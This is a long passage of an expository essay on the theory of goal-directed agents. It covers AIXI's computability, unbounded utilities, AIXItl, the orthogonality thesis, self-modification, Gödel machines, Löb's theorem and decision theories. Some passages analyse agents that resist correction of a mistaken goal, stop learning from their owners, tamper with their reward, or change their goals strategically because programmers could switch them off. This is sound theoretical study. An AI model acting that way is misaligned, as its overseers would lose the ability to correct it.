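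They also prove that AIXI itself is not computable, whichever programming language sets its weights. Suppose a program could calculate AIXI's action after every history. Then a computable environment could run this program and give a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what the program predicts. If the agent ever does anything else, the environment gives a reward of 1 at every later step. AIXI, following its own policy, would receive 0 forever and learn to expect almost nothing. But this environment has some positive weight w in AIXI's mixture, and it has predicted every observation correctly, so its weight relative to the other hypotheses never falls below w. Deviating is therefore always worth at least w, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Eventually that is more than AIXI expects from its own policy, which contradicts the assumption that the policy was the best.

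The same trick works against a computable agent that wants fewer paperclips, if the environment makes a paperclip at every step until the agent deviates. It does not work against an agent whose U gives every history the same number, because every policy is then best, including the one that always takes the first action on the list.

How far AIXI is from being computable depends on a detail of its definition. Hutter's original formula for an infinite future counts reward only in futures that never end. Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 and ends the interaction, while action B gives 0.01 and the interaction continues forever with no further reward. Under the original formula, the agent chooses B. Leike and Hutter recommend counting every reward the agent receives, which makes the agent more sensible and easier to approximate. This is also the standard definition in Wyeth and Hutter's work.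 The table gives Leike and Hutter's results for an agent with an infinite, discounted future.

| Agent | Exactly best policy | Nearly best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which is computable and never ends | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI, counting every reward received | Not computable, and possibly not limit computable | Limit computable |
| AIXI, counting only futures that never end | Not limit computable | Not limit computable |

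Leike and Hutter prove the last row only for some choices of programming language. The statement in their abstract that AIXI is not limit computable refers to this original definition.

Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent must be at least limit computable, because otherwise no ordinary program can approach it and it cannot guide practical work. Some agents that don't maximise reward also meet this standard. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike shows that two kinds of knowledge-seeking agent have limit-computable, nearly optimal policies if they look only a finite number of steps ahead. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) uses knowledge-seeking exploration to build a limit-computable agent that learns to do about as well as possible on average in the long run.

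The agents are still unusable. Hutter points out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that the guesses converge extremely slowly, and that we can never be sure whether they have reached the right action.

### Goals with no upper limit

The expected utilities existed in the cases discussed so far. De Blanc's theorem concerns goals for which they don't exist, even though a program can easily calculate U.

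Suppose hypothesis n has a probability of 2^(−n) and predicts that the agent will see 2ⁿ paperclips. If U is the number of paperclips, the expected utility is

1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which is infinite. A policy that makes one extra paperclip has the same infinite total, so the agent has no reason to prefer it. If U can also be arbitrarily negative, the sum might be 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which has no total at all.

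The problem would not arise if the probabilities fell faster, but they cannot fall fast enough in a prior that covers every computable environment. The largest number that an n-bit program can print grows faster than any computable function of n, while each extra bit only halves a program's probability. Adding a fixed number of bits to the program that prints this number gives a program for a world with that many paperclips, so the sum contains infinitely many terms of at least 1.

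Evidence can't remove these terms, because De Blanc's hypotheses agree with everything the agent has seen so far and the paperclips come later. The paperclips come whatever the agent does, so the hypotheses affect every policy. He concludes that if U has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined, and if U has no lower limit either, it is always undefined. The proof works with any program that can sometimes certify, from a finite run of observations, that U is at least some number, provided those numbers have no limit. The program doesn't have to calculate U exactly.

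De Blanc assumes that U depends only on what the agent observes, and he lists four ways to avoid the result. U could depend on something else, though he suspects the argument extends to some of those functions. U could be uncomputable. The agent could consider fewer hypotheses, such as only worlds with fewer than 10^80 paperclips, but if that limit were wrong, the agent could never learn this from evidence. The simplest option is to bound U above and below. His earlier paper *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proves that, for computable utility functions in a related setting, expected utilities converge if and only if U is bounded.

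A bound changes the goal, though. Suppose a designer replaces the number of paperclips, n, with n/(n + 1,000,000), which rises towards 1 but never reaches it. The new agent still prefers more paperclips to fewer, but it treats risk differently. Suppose an agent can either take a certain trillion paperclips or gamble on getting two trillion or none. An agent that counts paperclips would gamble if the chance of getting none were below one half. The agent with the bounded function would gamble only if that chance were below about one in two million.

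The infinite sum above also gives the expected value of the St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2ⁿ with probability 2^(−n). According to *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), many decision theorists have concluded from such cases that unbounded utilities are irrational. On that view, valuing paperclips without an upper limit would be a formal error, but only because there is no limit.

Other approaches keep unbounded utilities and rank the gambles without giving them ordinary expected values. *Evaluating the Infinite* uses infinite numbers of different sizes, so that a 50% chance of the St Petersburg gamble is worth half as much as the gamble. Comparisons between infinities of different sizes violate the continuity axiom, as strict priorities did.

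### AIXItl

*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2000) proposed AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI. AIXItl runs every short, fast program that could serve as an agent and follows the one with the highest justified value estimate, rather than approximating the mixture of hypotheses directly.

The designer limits each program's length to l bits and its computation time per step to t, and also sets a maximum length for proofs. Every candidate program must output an action and an estimate of the program's expected future reward under AIXI's mixture.

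1. Before acting, go through every string of bits up to the maximum proof length. Keep each program for which one of these strings is a valid proof that the program never claims more than its true value.
2. Discard programs longer than l.
3. At each step, run all the remaining programs on the history so far. If a program takes longer than t, stop it and set its claim to 0.
4. Take the action suggested by the program with the highest claim.
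5. Receive the next observation and return to the third instruction.

The proofs prevent programs from overestimating the reward they will earn. Without them, a program that always claimed the maximum reward would always be chosen, however bad the actions it recommended. Because AIXI's value is lower semicomputable, some programs make claims that are provably not too high and still come as close as desired to the best value. Hutter makes this argument for rewards. It suggests that a utility function could replace them if it passes Wyeth and Hutter's test, but that penalties that end at death would cause problems.

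There are about 2^l programs of length l, so each step takes time of order t × 2^l. If l = 100, about the length of a dozen characters of text, there are more than 10³⁰ programs. If each ran for a millionth of a second, choosing one action would take about three million times the age of the universe. Checking the proofs beforehand takes even longer, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

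In return, the value AIXItl claims after every history is at least as high as the value claimed by any program within the limits that has a short enough proof that it never overstates its value. This guarantee applies to claimed values, not to results. A program might act brilliantly without being able to justify its actions, and AIXItl would not use it. Switching programs can also do harm, which Hutter compares to taking over another player's chess game midway, when the new player may not understand the plan.

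The factor of 2^l in AIXItl's running time is the same whether the agent wants to make paperclips or destroy them. AIXItl is therefore a computable procedure that works the same way for a wide range of goals, but it is so slow that we can infer little from it about which goals an efficient agent could have.

### The strong orthogonality thesis

Yudkowsky's strong orthogonality thesis, as formulated on Arbital, is that an agent pursuing a goal need not be more complicated or less efficient than the goal itself requires. The weak thesis is only that some agent with the goal is possible, even if it is slow or oddly built.

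His main argument is a thought experiment. Suppose aliens credibly offered a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we made. We would have no special trouble estimating how many paperclips a plan would yield, or searching for a plan that yields a lot. We would still remember to eat, and would do scientific research if it helped. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake has to answer the same questions, so it should be able to do at least as well as someone who wants the money.

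The strong thesis would be false if wanting paperclips for their own sake required a mental defect, such as an inability to notice how pointless they are, because the agent might then be less capable than a person making them for pay. It would also be false if the goal of making paperclips were especially hard to keep or to pass on to a successor. Yudkowsky counts only the search for outward actions as part of a goal's own difficulty, so any such extra difficulty would count against the thesis.

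The thesis is consistent with some goals being extremely hard to achieve. One of Yudkowsky's examples is making the SHA512 hash of the universe's quantum state equal zero as often as possible. SHA512 scrambles any data into 512 bits, so random attempts would give zero about once in 10^154 tries, and nobody knows a better method. Even if aliens offered to pay us any sum to do this, we wouldn't know how, and neither would an agent that had this goal.

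In other cases the actions are easy to carry out but U is hard to evaluate. Suppose the machine's owner multiplies two secret 300-digit primes and publishes the product. U is the number of paperclips if the tenth digit of the smaller prime is even, and minus that number if it is odd. U can be written in a few lines, and the agent can easily make paperclips or leave the machine off. But to know which option has higher utility, it would have to factor the product, which no known method could do on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

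Hutter discusses encrypted messages, which rely on the same problem. AIXI would need to observe very little to decrypt one, because its definition puts no limit on calculation. AIXItl would need a set-up time far too long to be practical. A realistic agent that thinks odd and even equally likely would value any number of paperclips at zero on average, so its best plan might be to search the owner's desk for the primes. A person paid according to the same formula would do that too. The strong thesis therefore holds in both examples, but only because it compares the agent with someone paid to pursue the same goal, and either may fail.

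### Whether efficiency depends on the goal

The AI researcher Paul Christiano doubts that anyone should be confident in the strong thesis. In comments on the Arbital page, Yudkowsky proposes testing it by asking whether a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and about as good at technology. Christiano had in mind a stricter standard, under which the efficiency gap shrinks to nothing as agents become more sophisticated. If the maximiser had to be only 50% as efficient, he would call the thesis very likely, but he thinks 99% confidence is far too high even then.

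The alien argument doesn't settle this question, because it only compares wanting paperclips with being paid to make them. The proposed test compares an agent that wants paperclips with agents that want anything else. Even if wanting paperclips is no harder than being paid to make them, both might be less efficient than pursuing some other goal.

Christiano suggests three ways this could happen. A powerful agent may contain many internal processes, some of which tend to spread at the expense of the agent's overall goal. An agent that only wanted to expand its influence might spend less effort suppressing them. Or useful algorithms may be built around optimising what the agent senses, so that using them to pursue a goal about anything else takes a constant share of its resources. If that share were a tenth, the agent would fail the 95% test however sophisticated it became.

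Third, he suggests that a goal may have to shape an agent's behaviour at many levels of detail, instead of being specified once at the top. For example, the chess program described earlier was fast because of a shortcut that was useless for the goal of losing. If efficient agents depend on many such shortcuts, replacing U could mean rebuilding much of the agent. A more complicated goal would then be at least slightly harder to pursue.

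These doubts don't favour sensible goals over strange ones. Christiano expects that if the thesis fails, it is much more likely to fail for human values than for a simple goal like making paperclips. He also considers the resulting disadvantage regrettable but not catastrophic. In a toy model of two projects whose productivity varies randomly by about a factor of two, a 5% disadvantage lowers the weaker project's chance of being more productive from 50% to about 48%.

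According to Arbital, Christiano gives some weight to the possibility that only certain goals can remain stable in powerful agents with limited resources, perhaps because training can adequately supervise only goals about sense data. For example, it is easier to check whether a camera shows a paperclip than whether the paperclip is really there. This isn't his main expectation, and it would restrict benevolent goals about the world as much as the goal of making paperclips. The Arbital page also accepts that some designs restrict which goals an agent can have, since AIXItl can directly pursue only functions of its own inputs.

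Yudkowsky argues that slow procedures already exist for goals other than valuing sentient life. Anyone who thinks all capable agents will come to value sentient life must therefore claim that researchers can make these procedures efficient for protecting life but not for making paperclips. This is a fair challenge to that view, but it is less effective against Christiano, who favours no particular goal and thinks the argument is robust only for agents with unlimited computing power.

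No existing theorem covers efficient agents. To prove the strong thesis, someone would need a definition of efficiency that allows comparisons between agents with different goals, and a way to measure how hard each goal is without assuming the thesis is true. They would then need a method that turns an efficient agent for one goal into an agent for any other goal of similar difficulty, with a small and known loss. This would be trivial if every efficient agent contained a planner that could find the policy producing the most X for any X, because a designer could just change X. Christiano's third suggestion is that efficient agents may contain no such planner. To refute the thesis, a critic would have to find a goal that a paid agent could pursue efficiently, and prove that every agent with that goal as its own must be slower.

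## Whether a goal survives self-modification

AIXI cannot change its own goal, because its formula lies outside the environment it acts on. A robot with arms and access to a keyboard, however, could rewrite its own program. Arbital concedes that the orthogonality thesis could therefore fail if every agent that can inspect and rewrite itself ends up with one particular utility function, and such agents have a large advantage over all others.

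### Gandhi and the pill

The usual reply is a thought experiment. Gandhi does not want people to commit murder, and someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill. He refuses it because he expects that he would kill people after taking it, and he thinks that would be bad.

Let U be an agent's present utility function and W a proposed replacement. A successor with goal U would follow the policy π(U), and a successor with goal W would follow π(W). The agent compares the two by its present goal:

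E[U | π(U)] ≥ E[U | π(W)]

The inequality holds because π(U) has the highest expected U of all the available policies, including π(W). Suppose a factory has enough steel for 1,000 paperclips or 1,000 thumbtacks. A successor whose goal was thumbtacks would make 1,000 of them and rate that outcome highly. But the agent deciding whether to become that successor counts paperclips, so it scores the change at 0 and keeping its goal at 1,000.

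The argument does not require W to be worse than U in any other sense. A paperclip maximiser would refuse a pill that made it care about all sentient life, for the same reason Gandhi refuses his. Anyone who thinks reflection would reveal the right goal has to deny that the agent should judge the change by U alone.

According to Arbital, this reasoning does not also make every belief permanent. An agent that thinks the sky is green expects a successor that thinks it is blue to be wrong. But if the agent has some doubt about the sky's colour, it wants its successor to check a sensor and believe what the evidence supports. A paperclip maximiser, by contrast, does not expect any sensor reading to make wanting thumbtacks a better way of getting paperclips.

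The inequality assumes that the agent can foresee how each successor would act and scores those actions by U. It also assumes that both successors are equally capable, and that a goal makes a difference only through the actions it leads to. This last assumption fails if U mentions the agent's own goal or if other people can see what the goal is.

### Three ways to value a future self

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three kinds of agent that judge their futures differently. In its model, each action consists of something the agent does in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step.

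- A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent scores the future by its present utility function, but predicts its actions as if its present policy would remain in control.
- A realistic agent also scores the future by its present utility function, but predicts that a successor with a new goal will act on the new goal.

Suppose an agent has ten shifts ahead of it. Its utility function gives 0.8 for each shift in which it runs its machine and 0 for each shift in which the machine is off. Before the first shift, it can replace this function with one that gives 1 to everything. A successor with the new function would have no reason to run the machine, so we assume it would leave it off. Without discounting, the agents value their options as follows.

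| Agent | Keep the goal | Replace the goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | Replace |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Either |
| Realistic | 8 | 0 | Keep |

Everitt and colleagues use the example of an agent that earns rewards by winning at chess. It discovers a bug in the text interface that lets it set its utility to 1 forever by typing a command. A hedonistic agent types the command. A realistic agent keeps playing because it foresees that its successor would not try to win.

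They also prove general versions of these results. A hedonistic agent gets the highest possible score by replacing its goal with one that everything satisfies. An ignorant agent sees no difference between modifying itself and staying the same, so it may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function. If a later policy acted badly after an observation that the agent considered possible, the agent would have given that policy a lower value and chosen another.

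Hibbard had already proved that an agent will not change its utility function if it modifies itself only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues drop that restriction. Their realistic agent can break ties in any way, and the only changes it makes are harmless, such as switching to a faster program that behaves the same way. The guarantee covers only situations the agent reaches, and it assumes the agent knows which of its actions modify it. It also does not stop an agent whose utility function scores observations from using a delusion box.

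"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" concludes that self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates its effects and judges them by its current utility function. The "only if" part is less secure, because the proof covers only the two other kinds of agent the paper considers.

The hedonistic agent comes closest to the original worry, since self-modification leads it to the same goal wherever it starts. But every outcome satisfies that goal. A hedonistic agent that first wanted to cure malaria would give up its goal as readily as one that first wanted paperclips. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, discuss a similar agent, which tampers with the memory unit that records its progress. They suggest that its final goal was always a high number in the memory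 unit, and that its designers were wrong about this.

A realistic agent, however, will resist correction if its designer typed "thumbtacks" and meant "paperclips". If it learns by letting its owner overwrite its utility function, it will also want to stop learning. Dewey's value learners, described earlier, can avoid this second problem. A realistic value learner would preserve the formula that averages over its candidate utility functions, and learning doesn't change that formula.

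### Gödel machines

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an agent that can rewrite all of its own software and specifies when it may do so. The agent starts with a program for acting in the world, which can be a poor one, and a program that searches for proofs. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its initial software, what its designer knows about the environment, and a utility function u.

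The designer can choose any u that the axioms can express. The standard choice is the expected sum of future rewards, but Schmidhuber also mentions worst-case performance and reward per unit of time. Because u can depend on the states of both the environment and the machine, it can represent goals that AIXItl cannot pursue directly. For a goal about paperclips, the designer would still have to define a paperclip in the language of the axioms.

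While the machine acts, its proof searcher generates candidate programs and tries to prove, for each one, that

u(switch to the candidate now) > u(keep searching)

If it finds such a proof in time, the machine runs the candidate, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

Suppose 100 shifts remain, the present program makes 500 paperclips per shift, and the searcher has found a program that makes 600 and would find one that makes 700 after ten more shifts. Waiting yields 10 × 500 + 90 × 700 = 68,000 paperclips. If the 600-paperclip program deletes the searcher, switching yields only 60,000, so the machine waits. If that program keeps the searcher and does not slow it down, switching yields 10 × 600 + 90 × 700 = 69,000, so the machine switches as soon as it can prove this.

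Schmidhuber's optimality theorem generalises the example. Whenever the machine rewrites itself, doing so is better than waiting for any alternative the searcher would find later. The proof is short because the option to keep searching already includes every later rewrite. He assumes that the axioms are consistent, but they also have to be true, because consistent axioms can still misdescribe the hardware.

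The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever improve. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements, and the machine has to ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove. Schmidhuber notes that for some environments and utility functions, the machine can never prove that any rewrite is worthwhile. It would then run its first program forever, even if that program were terrible.

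A Gödel machine can even replace its utility function u, but only after proving that the replacement is better according to the old u. Since u takes the use of computing resources into account, a shorter formula that leads to the same choices might qualify. To switch its goal from paperclips to happiness, the machine would have to prove that the switch would serve the goal of making paperclips.

The machine's intelligence is less likely than its goal to survive self-modification. If repeating one simple action forever maximises reward, Schmidhuber expects that the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

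### The Löbian obstacle

An agent that relies on proofs has trouble trusting a successor that reasons as it does. Suppose an agent acts only when its axioms prove that the action will lead to more paperclips, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The agent cannot check the successor's proofs because they do not exist yet, so it needs a general assurance that whatever the axioms prove is true.

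No consistent proof system S that is at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic can prove that all its own theorems are true. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. In the version given in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), if S proves "if S proves X, then X", then S proves X. Let X be the statement that 0 = 1. If S could prove that all its theorems are true, it could prove "if S proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, S would then prove that 0 = 1, so S would be inconsistent.

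LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes an agent as tiling when it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn, like tiles repeating across a floor. Such an agent faces the Löbian obstacle. It can often prove that a weaker proof system is reliable, but if every generation has to use a weaker system than the one before, later generations may be unable to prove anything useful.

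There are partial ways around the obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) mentions two constructions from earlier work in which each agent in an infinite series can justify activating the next, and their power to prove things never falls below a set level. The paper also considers a successor that is forbidden to act and only searches for proofs, which the first agent checks before relying on them, but this restriction gives up most of what the agent wanted a successor for.

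*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds the same problem in standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie many models of agents in game theory and philosophy. These logics become inconsistent when agents can form sentences about their own reasoning. The paper proposes two alternatives that avoid the inconsistency.

Löb's theorem applies to every statement, whatever its subject, so proving that a successor is trustworthy is as hard for an agent that wants to protect sentient life as for one that wants paperclips.

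### Trusting a successor without proof

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport build on this by sketching theorems about when an expected-utility maximiser has no reason to modify itself. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which means they take the action they would have wanted to commit to before observing anything.

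A bet illustrates the theory. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, she pays the agent $100, but only if she predicts that it would have paid her on heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, an agent that takes the result into account expects only to lose $10 by paying, so it refuses.

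Such an agent would therefore want to rewrite itself before the toss so that it will pay. The rewrite changes its decision procedure but not its goal, which is still to have as much money as possible. An updateless agent pays without rewriting itself.

The simplest of the theorems concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. It assumes fairness, meaning that the agent's results depend on its outward behaviour and not on how it makes decisions. Under this assumption, every policy that involves self-modification has the same expected utility as some policy that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent settles its whole policy in a single calculation and never has to trust a later decision.

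A more realistic agent makes each choice as it arises, without knowing what it will choose later. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses between a red and a green button twice, and forgets the first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will prefer red, even though choosing green twice would pay more.

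Demski and colleagues prove that this agent doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself either, but they have to assume that such coordination problems do not arise. They also assume that each modification changes the agent's response to only one observation. Their most demanding assumption is that the agent can accurately estimate the value of a future choice without knowing which choice it will make. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is.

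A follow-up draft, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes that assumption for an agent that learns from repeated decisions. The agent's average preference for modifying itself shrinks to zero over time, provided that either the decisions have a suitable structure or the agent keeps trying every option, though less and less often. Even then, the agent could prefer a modification on rare occasions, and one irreversible modification could be enough to change its goal. The draft keeps the limit of one response per modification and leaves open what happens if the successor makes its own estimates.

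These theorems allow U to be about anything, as long as the problem is fair, and so did the tiling designs researchers had produced by 2017. According to Arbital, the most advanced of those designs needed computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements it considered. For statements of size 10, this could mean 2^(2¹⁰) steps, or about 10³⁰⁸. Such designs are therefore good evidence that a reflective agent can have a strange goal, but poor evidence that it can also be efficient.

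### Goals that mention the agent's own goal

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that most agents would try to preserve their goals. According to Miller and colleagues, he also allowed for exceptions, such as an agent that cares what form its utility function takes.

Suppose U is the number of paperclips plus a bonus of b points if the successor wants thumbtacks. In the factory example, keeping the goal is worth 1,000 and changing it is worth b, so the agent changes its goal if b is more than 1,000. It still judges the change by its present goal, as Gandhi did, but U now depends on what the successor wants as well as what the successor does. Everitt and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that U does not depend on modifications.

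Omohundro's second exception is an agent whose utility function takes up a lot of storage. If U were an enormous table of outcomes, a paperclip maximiser might replace it with a rough summary and use the freed storage to run more machines.

Some agents only appear to change their goals. Suppose an agent wants paperclips if Goldbach's conjecture is true and thumbtacks if it is false. (The conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes.) If someone disproves the conjecture, the agent will switch from making paperclips to making thumbtacks, but its utility function covered that case from the start. As Miller and colleagues note about a similar example, the agent's only reason to rewrite the function would be to save memory.

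Self-referring goals do not inherently favor any particular values. In the factory example, the designer could have written the bonus to reward the agent for becoming kind, cruel or devoted to thumbtacks.

### Goals that others can see

An agent's goal can also matter before the agent acts on it, if other people can see the goal and respond to it. Suppose Alice has enough steel for 1,000 paperclips. She would give it to a paperclip maximiser if she trusted the agent to turn a fifth of it into thumbtacks for her. The agent promises to do so, but once it had the steel, it would get more utility by breaking the promise and making 1,000 paperclips. Alice foresees this and keeps the steel, so the agent makes no paperclips.

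If the agent first changes its utility function so that breaking the promise subtracts 500 points, and Alice can see that the change is real, she hands over the steel and the agent makes 800 paperclips. By its original goal, 800 is better than 0. The inequality in the Gandhi argument fails here because Alice's decision depends on which goal the agent has.

Miller and colleagues identify three conditions that are likely to hold when an agent has this kind of reason to change its goal. The agent expects the change to serve its old utility function better, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its goal, perhaps by reading its code or inferring the goal from its behaviour. The agent would do even better by pretending to change, so the others will look for evidence that is hard to fake.

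Some agents could win Alice's trust without changing their goals. If Alice can predict what the agent will do, an updateless paperclip maximiser will keep its promise, because a policy of keeping it leads to 800 paperclips and breaking it leads to none. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of decision theory probably matters in cases like this, but set the question aside. The agent would still need a new goal if Alice responded to the goal itself rather than to the behaviour she expected, but the fairness assumption excludes such cases.

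Löb's theorem can even help agents trust each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) describes a program that reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it finds a sufficiently short proof that the opponent will cooperate. When the program meets a copy of itself, each copy cooperates only if it finds such a proof about the other. Despite the apparent circularity, a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length shows that both searches succeed if the limit is high enough.

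Miller and colleagues describe other reasons for an agent to change its goal. Suppose two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one of them visibly hates receiving less than $80, the other will probably accept $20, though two such agents would both leave with nothing. An agent that would be miserable if it gave in to blackmail is a poor target for it. A paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies might make itself hate green paperclips. The enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, which would serve its original goal.

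A series of such changes can end badly by the original goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each changes its goal to value both products equally. They then meet a powerful agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Both agree, because by their shared goal the extra thumbtacks they can make by avoiding war outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The former paperclip maximiser now hates paperclips, although each change was an improvement by the goal it had at the time. It could have prevented this by making its first change conditional on never accepting a later one that was worse by its original goal, but its ally might then have trusted it less.

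Competition increases the pressure on an agent to change its goal. Miller and colleagues imagine many agents with the same technology competing for scarce resources, where a slight disadvantage is fatal and the agents can't agree to limit the competition. Each agent can gain resources by caring more about whatever makes others treat it well, so the weight it gives to its original goal shrinks towards zero. The survivors might end up with nearly the same utility function, or they might remain different, for example if aggressive agents do well against passive ones but badly against each other.

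Miller and colleagues present these cases as counterexamples to what they call the strong orthogonality thesis, that in every environment, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Yudkowsky uses the same name for a different thesis, about how the difficulty of creating an agent compares with the difficulty of pursuing its goal. Miller and colleagues accept what they call the weak thesis, that for more or less any pair of intelligence level and final goal, there is some environment where the two can go together. They also think the full thesis holds for an agent so powerful that it need not worry about how others treat it.

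Pressure from other agents favours goals that an agent benefits from being seen to have. These can include loyalty to allies, but also a taste for revenge or a refusal to compromise. In the paper's opening story, a paperclip maximiser changes its utility function to give one third of the weight to its programmers' desires and another third to human flourishing. It does this because the programmers could switch it off, and it expects to make more paperclips if they trust it. If the programmers had cared only about thumbtacks, the same reasoning would have led it to value thumbtacks.

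## Whether the decision procedure is itself free of values

An agent that rewrites itself to become updateless changes its decision procedure and keeps its goal, which suggests that the two are independent. But a procedure that accepts every utility function could still have values built into it. For example, a rule that always favoured safe options would influence what the agent did, whatever its goal.

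### Newcomb's problem

A predictor who is right 99% of the time sets out two boxes, one clear and one opaque. An agent can take the opaque box alone or take both. The clear box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1 million if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that the agent would take both. Its contents are already fixed when the agent chooses.

Evidential decision theory values an action by what the agent should expect on learning that it has taken that action. Taking one box is good news about what the box contains. Causal decision theory counts only what the action causes, and the agent can no longer change the contents. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit, 2004) describes the usual view that the two theories disagree only in cases like this one, where an action is evidence of something good but does not cause it.

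Let q be the agent's probability, before it chooses, that the opaque box is full.

| Theory | Take one box | Take both | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 990,000 | 11,000 | One |
| Causal | 1,000,000 × q | 1,000,000 × q + 1,000 | Both |

If we replace every dollar with a paperclip and let U be the number of paperclips the agent gets, the numbers in the table and both arguments stay the same. For an agent that wants fewer paperclips, the boxes could contain orders to melt some down. The dispute is over whether P(o | a) in the formula for expected utility means the probability of an outcome given the news of an action or the probability that the action would bring the outcome about, so it doesn't depend on what U measures.

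A utility function can reproduce the rival theory's choice in a single problem. If U subtracts 2,000 for taking both boxes, a causal agent takes one. But that agent would also take one box if somebody had tossed a coin to decide whether to fill the opaque box, and in that case an agent that only wants paperclips would take both under either theory.

An agent can lose money by following either theory. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an agent that sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly, finds out whether there is a scandal. He asks the agent for $100 million only if either there is no scandal and he predicts that it will pay, or if there is a scandal and he predicts that it will refuse. He explains all this in his request.

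An evidential agent pays, because paying would prove that there is no scandal. It therefore gets the message in the 99.6% of cases without a scandal, and its expected loss is $100.2 million. An agent that always refuses has an expected loss of $0.6 million. A causal agent refuses, because paying cannot prevent a scandal.

In another of their cases, the researcher can release a computer virus that will cost the causal agent at least $150 million unless it pays him $100 million. He releases the virus only if he is confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper, so the causal agent pays. An agent that would refuse never faces the threat. Soares and Fallenstein note that such problems arise no matter how an agent's preferences are encoded.

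The utility function U affects which situations are Newcomb problems. Suppose an agent and its exact copy each choose whether to cooperate, without communicating. If both cooperate, each gets 2 paperclips, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets none. If the agent values only its own paperclips, causal and evidential decision theory disagree. Causal theory recommends defecting, because that gains the agent one paperclip whatever the copy does, while evidential theory recommends cooperating, because the copy will do the same. But if the agent values all paperclips equally, what matters is the total, which is 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does. Cooperating then adds a paperclip whatever the copy does, so both theories recommend it.

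Each side in this dispute claims that its theory is the right way to pursue whatever the agent wants, so they disagree about which agents are making a formal error. If one side is right, an agent that follows the other theory makes that error whatever its goal.

### Risk

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a rational agent can give more weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble than expected utility allows. Suppose a gamble yields utility y with probability p and a lower utility x otherwise. Its risk-weighted expected utility is

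REU = x + r(p) × (y − x)

The agent is sure of at least x, and r(p) is the weight it gives to the chance of doing better. The function r rises from 0 to 1 as p does. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an even chance of 0 or 100 is worth 0 + 0.25 × 100 = 25, while its expected utility is 50. With more than two outcomes, the agent starts with the utility of the worst and adds each increase in utility from one outcome to the next, weighted by r of the probability of doing at least that well.

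This differs from caring less about each additional paperclip. An agent whose U levels off may refuse a gamble on paperclips, but it still values the gamble at its expected utility, whereas Buchak's agent is cautious about utility itself. In the earlier wire example, running the machine fast gives an even chance of 1,000 or 200 paperclips, and running it slowly gives 500.

| Goal | Rule | Run fast | Run slowly | Choice |
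|---|---|---|---|---|
| More paperclips | Expected utility | 600 | 500 | Fast |
| More paperclips | r(p) = p² | 400 | 500 | Slow |
| Fewer paperclips | Expected utility | −600 | −500 | Slow |
| Fewer paperclips | r(p) = p² | −800 | −500 | Slow |

Under expected utility, agents with exactly opposite goals rank every pair of options in opposite order. With r(p) = p², both may prefer to avoid the same gamble.

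In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak treats r as a third attitude, alongside utilities and probabilities. It measures how much success in good cases an agent will give up to protect itself in bad ones. It is not a belief, since two agents can agree about every probability and differ in r, nor is it a desire for any particular outcome.

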